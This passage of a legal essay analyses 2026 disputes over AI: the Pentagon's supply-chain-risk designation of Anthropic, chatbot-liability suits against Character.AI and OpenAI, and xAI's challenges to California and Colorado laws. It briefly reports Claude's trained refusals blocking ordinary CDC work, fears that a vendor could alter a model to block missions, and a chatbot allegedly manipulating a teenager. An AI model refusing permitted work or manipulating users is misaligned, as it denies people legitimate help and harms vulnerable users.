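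An installed copy of Claude is therefore more like an aircraft than this reply suggests. Anthropic needed these facts to show that it couldn't sabotage a military operation, but they make it harder to argue that Claude isn't equipment.

An air force usually owns its aircraft, while software companies license their products under terms of use. The law firm Wiley observes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that usage policies like Anthropic's are common among AI vendors, so a restriction that would be odd for a bomber is fairly ordinary for a model. This custom gives a seller a good reason to propose such terms but doesn't oblige a buyer to accept them. Other suppliers may not want them either, and Mistral leaves decisions about use to its defence customers.

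### A contractor who turns down some of the work

Anthropic's position looks more reasonable if the company is like a contractor. An engineering firm might agree to build runways for the air force but refuse to build prisons. The air force can hire another firm for the prisons, and the refusal doesn't suggest that the first firm will sabotage the runways.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute to an earlier one over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its Maven contract after thousands of its employees protested, and the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers.

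The contractor comparison fits the training of a new model, because Anthropic's staff would have to do that work. It fits an installed model less well, because nobody at Anthropic would have to do anything if the Pentagon used its existing copy of Claude for surveillance.

Anthropic also differed from a contractor who walks off the job, because its two limits had been in its terms from the start and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael, however, was worried about how much the military already depended on Claude, and Fortune (2026) reported that he called this dependence a shocking discovery. He recalled that Anthropic had asked Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

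Hegseth's two threats are less contradictory in this light than they seemed to the district court, which thought he could hardly call Anthropic a danger to national security days after suggesting that its product was essential to it. A buyer has most to fear from a supplier it can't do without. But Michael had reason to fear a refusal rather than sabotage.

### What neither comparison can settle

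Both comparisons help clarify who decides on lawful missions. The aircraft comparison doesn't show whether a company may refuse to sell, because an air force controls an aircraft only after buying it, and a manufacturer can choose to build only airliners. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business".

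The Defense Production Act of 1950 might override that freedom. It lets the president require companies to accept certain defence contracts and give them priority. Hegseth didn't carry out his threat to use it, so no court had to decide whether the act could also make a company drop its terms.

Neither comparison determines what the government may do to a company that refuses. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Likewise, an air force that dislikes a manufacturer's terms can buy from a competitor, but it would need a further reason to stop its caterers from flying on that manufacturer's airliners. Hegseth's announcement placed a roughly similar restriction on military suppliers by barring them from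 using Claude even for unrelated work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read the law as aimed at secret acts, not at a supplier that openly "insists on particular contracting terms". She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

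The 2018 law is broader, and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to disrupt or deny its use. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in that case that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

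Katsas was right that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into such refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The danger Katsas described would therefore come mainly from a future model. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it. That is a good safeguard, although no test can cover every situation.

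Katsas's reasoning could also apply to other AI developers. They commonly train their models to refuse certain requests, so the Pentagon might find a similar risk in any supplier it stopped trusting. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law didn't authorise the action against Anthropic, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

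On free speech, the judges disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and the wording of the two laws doesn't explain that disagreement. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won its contract, and that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the new term. Lin pointed out that the usage limits had also existed for years, and that nobody had called them a security risk until the argument became public. The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement. Michael's memo justifying the designation is better evidence. He lists the contract terms first, which supports Katsas's account, but he also complains of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which would be irrelevant if the dispute were only about a contract.

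| Question | Lin, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic? | Yes | Yes |
| May it designate Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, under the 2010 law | Yes, under the 2018 law |
| Did it retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| May a company refuse to sell for some lawful uses? | Not decided | Not decided |

Neither court had to rule on who chooses lawful missions, because Amodei had already agreed that the government does. Both laws concern information technology, which includes Claude whether it is more like an aircraft or a contractor, so neither result depended on that question. The judges did rely on facts about how Claude works, such as whether Anthropic can change an installed copy and whether training can make Claude refuse a task. Those facts matter to the comparisons too, but the judges could apply the statutes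 to them directly.

Huamani reported that the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model's use in defence work. The decision didn't revive Hegseth's wider order against doing any business with Anthropic, which Lin had found unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal her ruling.

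On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

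## The chatbot's output as speech or as a product

Judge Lin's First Amendment ruling protected what Anthropic's leaders had said about the Pentagon. Other AI companies have asked courts to protect what their models produce, mainly in lawsuits by people who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury and call it a defective product.

### What each label is worth

The First Amendment limits private lawsuits as well as statutes, because a court that orders someone to pay damages is using the power of the state. Plaintiffs can still win over some kinds of speech, such as defamation, threats and incitement to immediate violence, but American courts have otherwise rarely awarded damages for the effect of someone's words on an audience. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free speech organisation FIRE, cites a 1979 case in which a Florida federal court wouldn't hold a television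 network responsible for the violence of a boy supposedly addicted to violent programmes. A company that wins on First Amendment grounds early enough never has to face a jury or hand over its internal documents.

Plaintiffs prefer the word "product" because product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was careful. But courts don't usually count ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable under product law. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They wrote that a chart was like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use one. They added that software might also be a product if it failed to give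 the result it was designed for.

A chatbot supplies ideas in words, as the encyclopedia did, but it is also software that people rely on to function.

### Character.AI's argument

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months on the company's app, Character.AI, talking to chatbots modelled on characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the conversations were sexual and manipulative. She also sued the founders and Google, which had invested in the company.

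Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit. Its argument can be put in five steps:

1. The First Amendment protects conversations with video-game characters and with people on social media.
2. A conversation with a Character.AI chatbot is like both.
3. People have a right to receive speech, whatever its source.
4. A judgment for Garcia would reduce the speech that the app's users can receive.
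5. So the First Amendment bars the suit.

According to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025), the company also cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons and Dragons, and its lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference."

The company relied on its users' rights instead of claiming the chatbot's words as its own. As the think tank AEI pointed out, this let the court avoid deciding whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking. The company also argued that Character.AI was a service, and that product liability law does not cover services or ideas.

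### Judge Conway's order

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She found the second step incomplete because the company had shown that chatbots resembled protected media but not how, and had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Because the company had not said why courts protect video games, Conway could not check whether the same reason applied to a chatbot.

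Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, which left the question open for later in the case. The Courthouse News headline went further than her ruling. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", but that right helps the company only if the output is speech.

The product claims went ahead in part. Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, but not where she complained about the ideas or expressions in it. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) lists the alleged design defects, which differ in how closely they involve the chatbot's words:

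| Alleged defect | Would fixing it change what the chatbot says? |
|---|---|
| No check of users' ages | No |
| No way to report problems | No |
| No way to exclude indecent content | Yes, for users who exclude it |
| Characters with human mannerisms | Yes |

The law professor Jane Bambauer criticises Conway's free speech analysis but thinks this division is correct. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, she says the division let the court avoid the usual First Amendment defences. It works well for age checks, since a cinema can check a customer's age without changing the film, but less well for the characters' mannerisms. According to Verfassungsblog's *Artificial Constitutionalism?* (2025), the characters stuttered and paused as if they were typing, and a stutter that a playwright gives a character is part of the play.

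Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning is too broad, because it would also apply to a bookshop whose lack of age checks lets a child read a disturbing novel. FIRE quotes an Illinois judge who rejected a similar argument about addictive video games. The judge compared it to claiming that a law against cliffhangers wouldn't affect the content of books.

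Conway also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app. If that was true, Google was like a company that made a faulty motor for another company's blender.

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, but in January 2026 it settled the case, reportedly along with similar suits in New York, Colorado and Texas. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, which doesn't bind other judges.

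### Speech without a speaker

Garcia's lawyers argued that nobody was speaking when a chatbot answered her son:

1. Words are speech only if someone intends to communicate a message with them.
2. A language model has no intentions.
3. Nobody at the company chose the words either.
4. So the words are not speech.

To support the first premise, they cited *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court asked whether a man who burned a flag had meant to convey a message. They also cited a 1983 appeals court decision about Blackie, a cat whose owners had trained him to make sounds like human words. Bomboy (2025) writes in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* that the judges denied Blackie free speech rights because he wasn't a person. But nobody in Garcia's case claimed that the chatbot itself had rights.

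The first premise is the weakest. Courts ask about intention when someone burns a flag because most fires don't express anything, whereas words normally do. In the parade case that Judge Furman later relied on when he ruled for Baidu, the Supreme Court also said that protection doesn't require a clear message. Censorship is also possible without a speaker. If pebbles on a beach happened to spell a political slogan, a ban on photographing them because of the slogan would still suppress an idea.

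The second premise has better support. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* cites the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" and argued that their output has no communicative intent behind it. Models can now plan and pursue goals, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed, so it is less obvious that they intend nothing. This doesn't help Character Technologies much, because a model that plans still isn't a person with constitutional rights.

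### The developer's choices

Free speech groups dispute the third premise. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) describes the human choices that go into making a chatbot. Developers select the training data, employees label it, and reviewers grade the model's draft answers against the company's standards. The company may then write instructions about what the chatbot should emphasise or refuse to discuss. In the brief's clearest example, programmers at Elon Musk's company X had reportedly told its chatbot to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

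That was plainly a human message. But Character Technologies made a chatbot affectionate in general, and no employee decided what it would say to Setzer, whereas a newspaper editor, the comparison used in the Baidu case, sees the stories before printing them.

The two groups answer that unpredictability isn't new. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the rules for a simple chatbot called ELIZA, which asked about other relatives when a user mentioned "my mother". He couldn't foresee every reply because they depended on what users typed. The groups also compare developers to cable operators, whose choice of channels is expressive even though they don't control every word on those channels. However, this comparison only supports protecting the choice of channels, not treating each programme as the operator's own speech.

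Conway based her doubts on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court's majority explained that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed from other people's posts. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett distinguished algorithms that carry out a human choice, by removing posts that support a position the company wants to exclude, from algorithms that show each user whatever they predict that user will like. She thought the First Amendment might apply differently to the second kind. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the output of that kind.

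FIRE objects that Barrett wrote only for herself, about facts that weren't before the court, and concluded only that the answer "might" be different. But Conway was only explaining why she wouldn't yet decide whether the output was speech, and "might" is enough to support that. The objection would be serious if she had held that the output wasn't speech.

Bambauer's more basic objection is that a studio making a superhero film purely to please its audience is still making speech, so giving people what they want doesn't remove protection. That is right, but screenwriters choose each line of a film, so Barrett's distinction is more persuasive if it depends on whether a person chose the content than if it depends on pleasing the audience.

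Garcia had trouble with this point too. Her complaint called the chatbot's output the defendants' own words and said they controlled every character, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody was speaking. She could have replied that controlling a machine isn't the same as speaking through it, since a carmaker decides when a seat-belt alarm sounds without expressing an opinion each time. But that analogy is limited because the chatbot, unlike the alarm, tells stories and professes love.

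### What listeners can claim

The argument from listeners' rights avoids most of these difficulties. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. Justice William Brennan wrote that it didn't matter whether foreign governments had a right to send it, because Americans had a right to receive it. On this view, a chatbot's users have a claim even if the chatbot has no rights or intentions.

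The view that chatbot output is never speech is hard to defend. Bambauer asks whether Florida could forbid ChatGPT to criticise its governor. FIRE asks whether the government could order every AI system to leave out the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots of the Second World War, when a student asks about military history. Under that view, the First Amendment would be little obstacle to either law.

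This makes a strong case that the First Amendment applies to chatbots, but not that it barred Garcia's suit. A duty to check users' ages doesn't suppress an idea the way a ban on criticising the governor does. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that treating output as speech wouldn't rule out liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), points out that speech can be incitement, a threat or sexual exploitation.

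The comparison with video games rests on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to children. The Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and that interactivity was nothing new in storytelling. By that reasoning, the user's part in creating a chatbot's output doesn't by itself prevent the output from being speech.

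*Brown* doesn't settle whether speech needs a human author, which matters for chatbots because they have willing listeners but no author for each line. People had written the games' dialogue and players wanted to hear it, so the justices didn't have to decide whether protection depended on the author or the listeners.

Children's rights as listeners are also narrower for sexual material. *Brown* left in place an older rule allowing states to keep such material from children, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that the idea of a child's constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator" was repugnant.

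Eugene Volokh, who wrote the search engine paper for Google, has the best reply for developers. *Romeo and Juliet* presents teenage suicide romantically, and he doesn't think a jury should decide whether that was reasonable. If juries did, authors would have to write for the most vulnerable member of every audience. But a chatbot responds to one user and adapts to what that user says, so its replies are closer to private conversation than to a play, and the law sometimes punishes private conversation. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free speech defence.

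The company's comparison with people on social media could therefore hurt its own case. If talking to a chatbot is like talking to a person, a court can ask how it would treat a person who had said the same things.

### Speaker or host

Internet companies often prefer another defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It can protect a host even from a defamation claim, where the First Amendment might not. According to FIRE, a 1997 appeals court decision extended this immunity to companies that knew about the harmful content, and hundreds of other courts followed it.

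Section 230's immunity doesn't cover content that a company helped create. A developer that calls a chatbot's output its own expression comes close to admitting that it helped create that output, which makes it hard to claim that it was only passing on someone else's words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that it doesn't protect companies from suits over what their AI models generate. As of October 2025, no company had invoked the immunity in the chatbot cases, according to Bloomberg Government.

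This conflict can arise even for companies that only recommend other people's posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a dangerous challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The judges reasoned that if choosing posts was TikTok's own speech, as *Moody* suggested, Section 230 didn't protect it. Other courts have read the immunity more broadly.

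A developer can rely on listeners' rights to argue that a chatbot's output is speech without saying whose speech it is. But Section 230 applies only if someone else provided the information. Character Technologies could point to users who write descriptions of characters, and a chatbot that quotes a website word for word is acting more like a host. Neither point applies to a reply that the model generated itself.

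Classifying output as speech has a drawback for developers outside Section 230 as well. FIRE argues that output must be speech because people have sued over defamatory output, and only speech can defame. The argument is sound, but it also means that a developer can't use speech status to escape every claim. OpenAI won one of these suits in Georgia two days before Conway's order, over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented against a radio host. The law firm Davis+Gilbert thought the ruling seemed to treat output as protected, but OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law, partly because the journalist who received the false story hadn't believed it.

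### The Florida State University shooting

The suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people, raise the same questions about facts instead of fiction. Phoenix Ikner, a student, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the area near the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone who could call the police.

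OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged crime. In September OpenAI told the court that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Joshi replied that the First Amendment couldn't shield the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that by October OpenAI was seeking dismissal of three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for someone's criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT isn't a product.

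The first of those two arguments combines the claim that users are to blame for misuse with the claim that stating facts is speech. Much precedent supports it, but *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is an exception. In that case, a federal appeals court allowed a suit against a publisher after a murderer followed its manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Nothing similar is known about OpenAI. Relying on *Rice* would also reverse the usual roles, because the plaintiffs would benefit from showing an intention behind the words.

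Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that OpenAI could not easily have noticed a threat, because someone frightened of school shootings might also ask what would happen after one at Florida State. That is a fair point about any single question. But unlike a publisher, which doesn't hear from its readers, ChatGPT receives the whole series of questions, and several that are harmless alone may be alarming together.

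The First Amendment is a weak answer to Joshi's demand for an alert, because the demand concerns what OpenAI does with a user's messages, not what ChatGPT tells the user. OpenAI's denial of a duty to warn is more relevant. American law doesn't usually require people to prevent a stranger's crime, but California's highest court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. Joshi's lawyers may therefore need to rely more on a comparison with therapists than on one with manufacturers.

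Many other courts may reach these questions first. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that about two dozen suits over ChatGPT could soon become 50 or more. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to state court in September. That ruling decided only which court would hear the suit.

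### Statutes that choose "product"

Legislators can settle part of this question without waiting for the courts. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by them sue developers. If it passed, a developer could no longer defeat a claim by arguing that its chatbot was a service rather than a product.

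The developer could still raise the First Amendment, because Congress can't remove a constitutional right by relabelling what it protects. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, goes further and argues that calling a model a product changes nothing, since books and films are products too. The Constitution does protect their contents, but a reader harmed by a book's toxic ink can sue the manufacturer without raising a free speech question. Judges applying the AI LEAD Act would still need something like Conway's division between an app's design and its ideas.

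The European Union has already defined software as a product in its 2024 Product Liability Directive. The directive's explanatory text includes AI systems, whether they run on a customer's device or over the internet. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proof that it was careless. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove a defect, a court can presume the defect when the victim shows that it is likely.

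Developers have less room for a speech defence in Europe. Verfassungsblog explains that European courts weigh freedom of expression against other rights and give it less priority than American courts do. But the explanatory text of the EU's product liability directive says that information, such as the contents of e-books, is not a product.

The EU's top court made that distinction under the previous directive, in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. A column had advised readers to treat pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the printed paper. If a chatbot gives someone the same advice after 9 December, that person can argue that the software malfunctioned,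 and the developer can argue that it only supplied information.

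## Model design and disclosure as speech: xAI's suits against California and Colorado

Character Technologies raised the First Amendment to defend itself against a mother's claim for damages. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has used it to challenge state laws before any official enforced them against the company. It sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data, and Colorado in April 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems. Winning a damages case saves a company from paying one family, while having a statute struck down frees it from the duty altogether and may free its competitors too.

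California wants xAI to publish a statement about Grok, and that statement is speech however Grok is classified. In the Colorado suit, xAI argues that designing Grok is a kind of speech, so only that suit needs an analogy to classify the model.

### Compelled speech and the Zauderer test

A law compels speech when it requires someone to say something. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that a state couldn't make schoolchildren salute the flag. In 1988 it applied that principle to statements of fact when it struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their past collections had reached charities.

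Applied without exceptions, this principle would bar laws that require ingredient lists. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about his own service.

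Courts choose among three tests, and the choice often decides the case:

| Test | Typical use | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that single out speech for its content or viewpoint | A compelling interest, and a rule tightly fitted to it |
| *Central Hudson* | Limits on commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the rule directly advances without going further than necessary |
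| *Zauderer* | Required disclosure of uncontroversial facts about a product or service | A reasonable connection to the state's interest, and no undue burden |

### California's summary of training data

California's AB 2013 covers anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, and applies to models released since January 2022. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must address, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer paid for it. The EU AI Act requires a similar summary, but xAI can't challenge a European law under the First Amendment.

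xAI claimed that AB 2013 was too vague, took its trade secrets without compensation and compelled it to speak. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company asked for strict scrutiny on two grounds. One was that the law dictates the content of a statement. That is true, but it is equally true of every ingredient list.

xAI also argued that California favours some viewpoints. AB 2013 exempts systems for network security, aircraft and national defence, and a legislative analysis spoke of finding and reducing bias in AI. xAI inferred that California hoped to change what Grok says by exposing its training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, finds the argument about exemptions weak, and it is, because exempting aircraft systems from disclosure doesn't favour any opinion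 about aviation. The argument about bias is more serious, because a state could use disclosure to put pressure on speakers it dislikes. However, as Sokhansanj notes, the law doesn't require developers to report on bias.

xAI also made a practical argument that didn't depend on any theory of speech. Consumers judge a model by how well it performs, it said, and only rivals know what to do with a list of datasets. It already published "model cards" about its models' outputs, which it thought more useful.

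### Judge Bernal's order

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the summary was probably commercial speech, because it informs people who are choosing between products. Someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data, and Bernal saw "nothing political" in that. He also noted that xAI's best quotation, about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator.

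Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, the easiest test for a state to pass. He was inclined to regard the required information as factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertisements. Under *Central Hudson*, he wrote, it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the summaries. But he accepted that evidence might later show that they help very little, or that California asks for more than it needs. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but xAI had to show that it was likely to.

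xAI's other claims did not persuade Bernal either. He observed that xAI called the word "dataset" unclear but used it easily throughout its own complaint. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the company hadn't identified its trade secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

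The precedent that helps xAI most is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel that sided with another of Musk's companies against a California law requiring social media platforms to report on content moderation. The reports had to explain how a platform defined terms such as hate speech and extremism, and any definition of extremism takes a political position. AB 2013 is closer to an ingredient list, because disclosing the number of data points in a dataset takes no such position, so Bernal was right to treat that law less strictly.

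But an ingredient list is useful because it is specific. The words "plant products" would not warn a person with a nut allergy about almonds. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships and users, and that xAI's summary is similarly broad. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI reveals hardly any secrets, but consumers learn hardly anything. Requiring more detail would make the law more useful to consumers, but it would also strengthen xAI's objections.

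### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. California answered that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In July 2026 the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* argues for relaxed review of laws that help accurate information about commercial products to circulate. The institute's reason is itself about free speech, since a few companies control what the public can find out about systems that influence what people read.

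The judges heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to post their summaries.

Another Ninth Circuit ruling that month suggests the judges may look closely at what each disclosure rule requires. Business groups had challenged California's climate reporting laws under the First Amendment. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* says the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and on financial risks from climate change.

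xAI's position would affect much more than AB 2013. Sokhansanj points out that the company wants to confine *Zauderer* to preventing deception, or to speech that proposes a sale. Courts that agreed might have to reconsider California's SB 53, New York's law on frontier models, and ordinary disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

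Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024, was largely the kind of law that opponents of SB 1047 had said they preferred, because it regulated uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers of systems used for such decisions had to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a group, and publish how they managed the risk. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* says a developer that discovered its system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Businesses using the systems had to assess the systems' effects every year, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

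xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) accused Colorado of trying to build its own opinions "into the very fabric of AI systems". The company's argument can be put in five steps:

1. An editor's choices about what to publish are speech.
2. A developer makes similar choices when it selects data, rewards some answers over others and writes a model's instructions.
3. So designing Grok is speech.
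4. To comply with SB 24-205, xAI would have to change how Grok answers.
5. A state can't make a speaker change its message to suit the state's opinions.

xAI thus claimed the choices behind Grok's answers as its own expression, whereas Character Technologies had relied on its users' right to hear its chatbots. R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* agrees that the choices in the second step reflect a developer's values. Inserra (2026), in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls them "functionally identical" to those of a newspaper's editorial board. The trade group NetChoice likewise described the law as a mandate on "editorial discretion".

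The fifth step has good support. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding sites expressing messages she disagreed with. Inserra adds a 2026 case in which the Court ruled 8–1 for a Christian counsellor because Colorado's ban on conversion therapy restricted what she could say to clients. So a state can't avoid the First Amendment by calling a professional's words a treatment.

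### Editing a newspaper or rejecting an applicant

The comparison with an editor works well when somebody asks Grok whether affirmative action is fair. xAI has decided how Grok should approach such questions, and a law dictating the answer would be much like the Florida law that made newspapers print politicians' replies.

The comparison to speech works badly when a personnel manager asks Grok to rank forty applicants. xAI's complaint mentions that employers can use Grok to screen résumés and that mortgage brokers can use it in underwriting. A ranking may consist of words, but its main effect is that some people don't get an interview. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2006, when it wrote that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech.

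Newspapers don't have complete editorial freedom. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), a newspaper had printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women, and argued that the First Amendment protected this editorial choice. The Supreme Court ruled against it because the columns helped employers discriminate illegally. So even if xAI is exactly like a newspaper, it doesn't follow that it may help employers discriminate illegally.

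Credit scores are harder to classify as conduct, because a score is information that one business sends to another. But in 1985 the Supreme Court let a company collect damages for a false credit report without the extra proof that the First Amendment often requires, partly because the report went to only a few subscribers and did not concern a public issue. So even if credit scores are speech, the state may still have plenty of room to regulate them.

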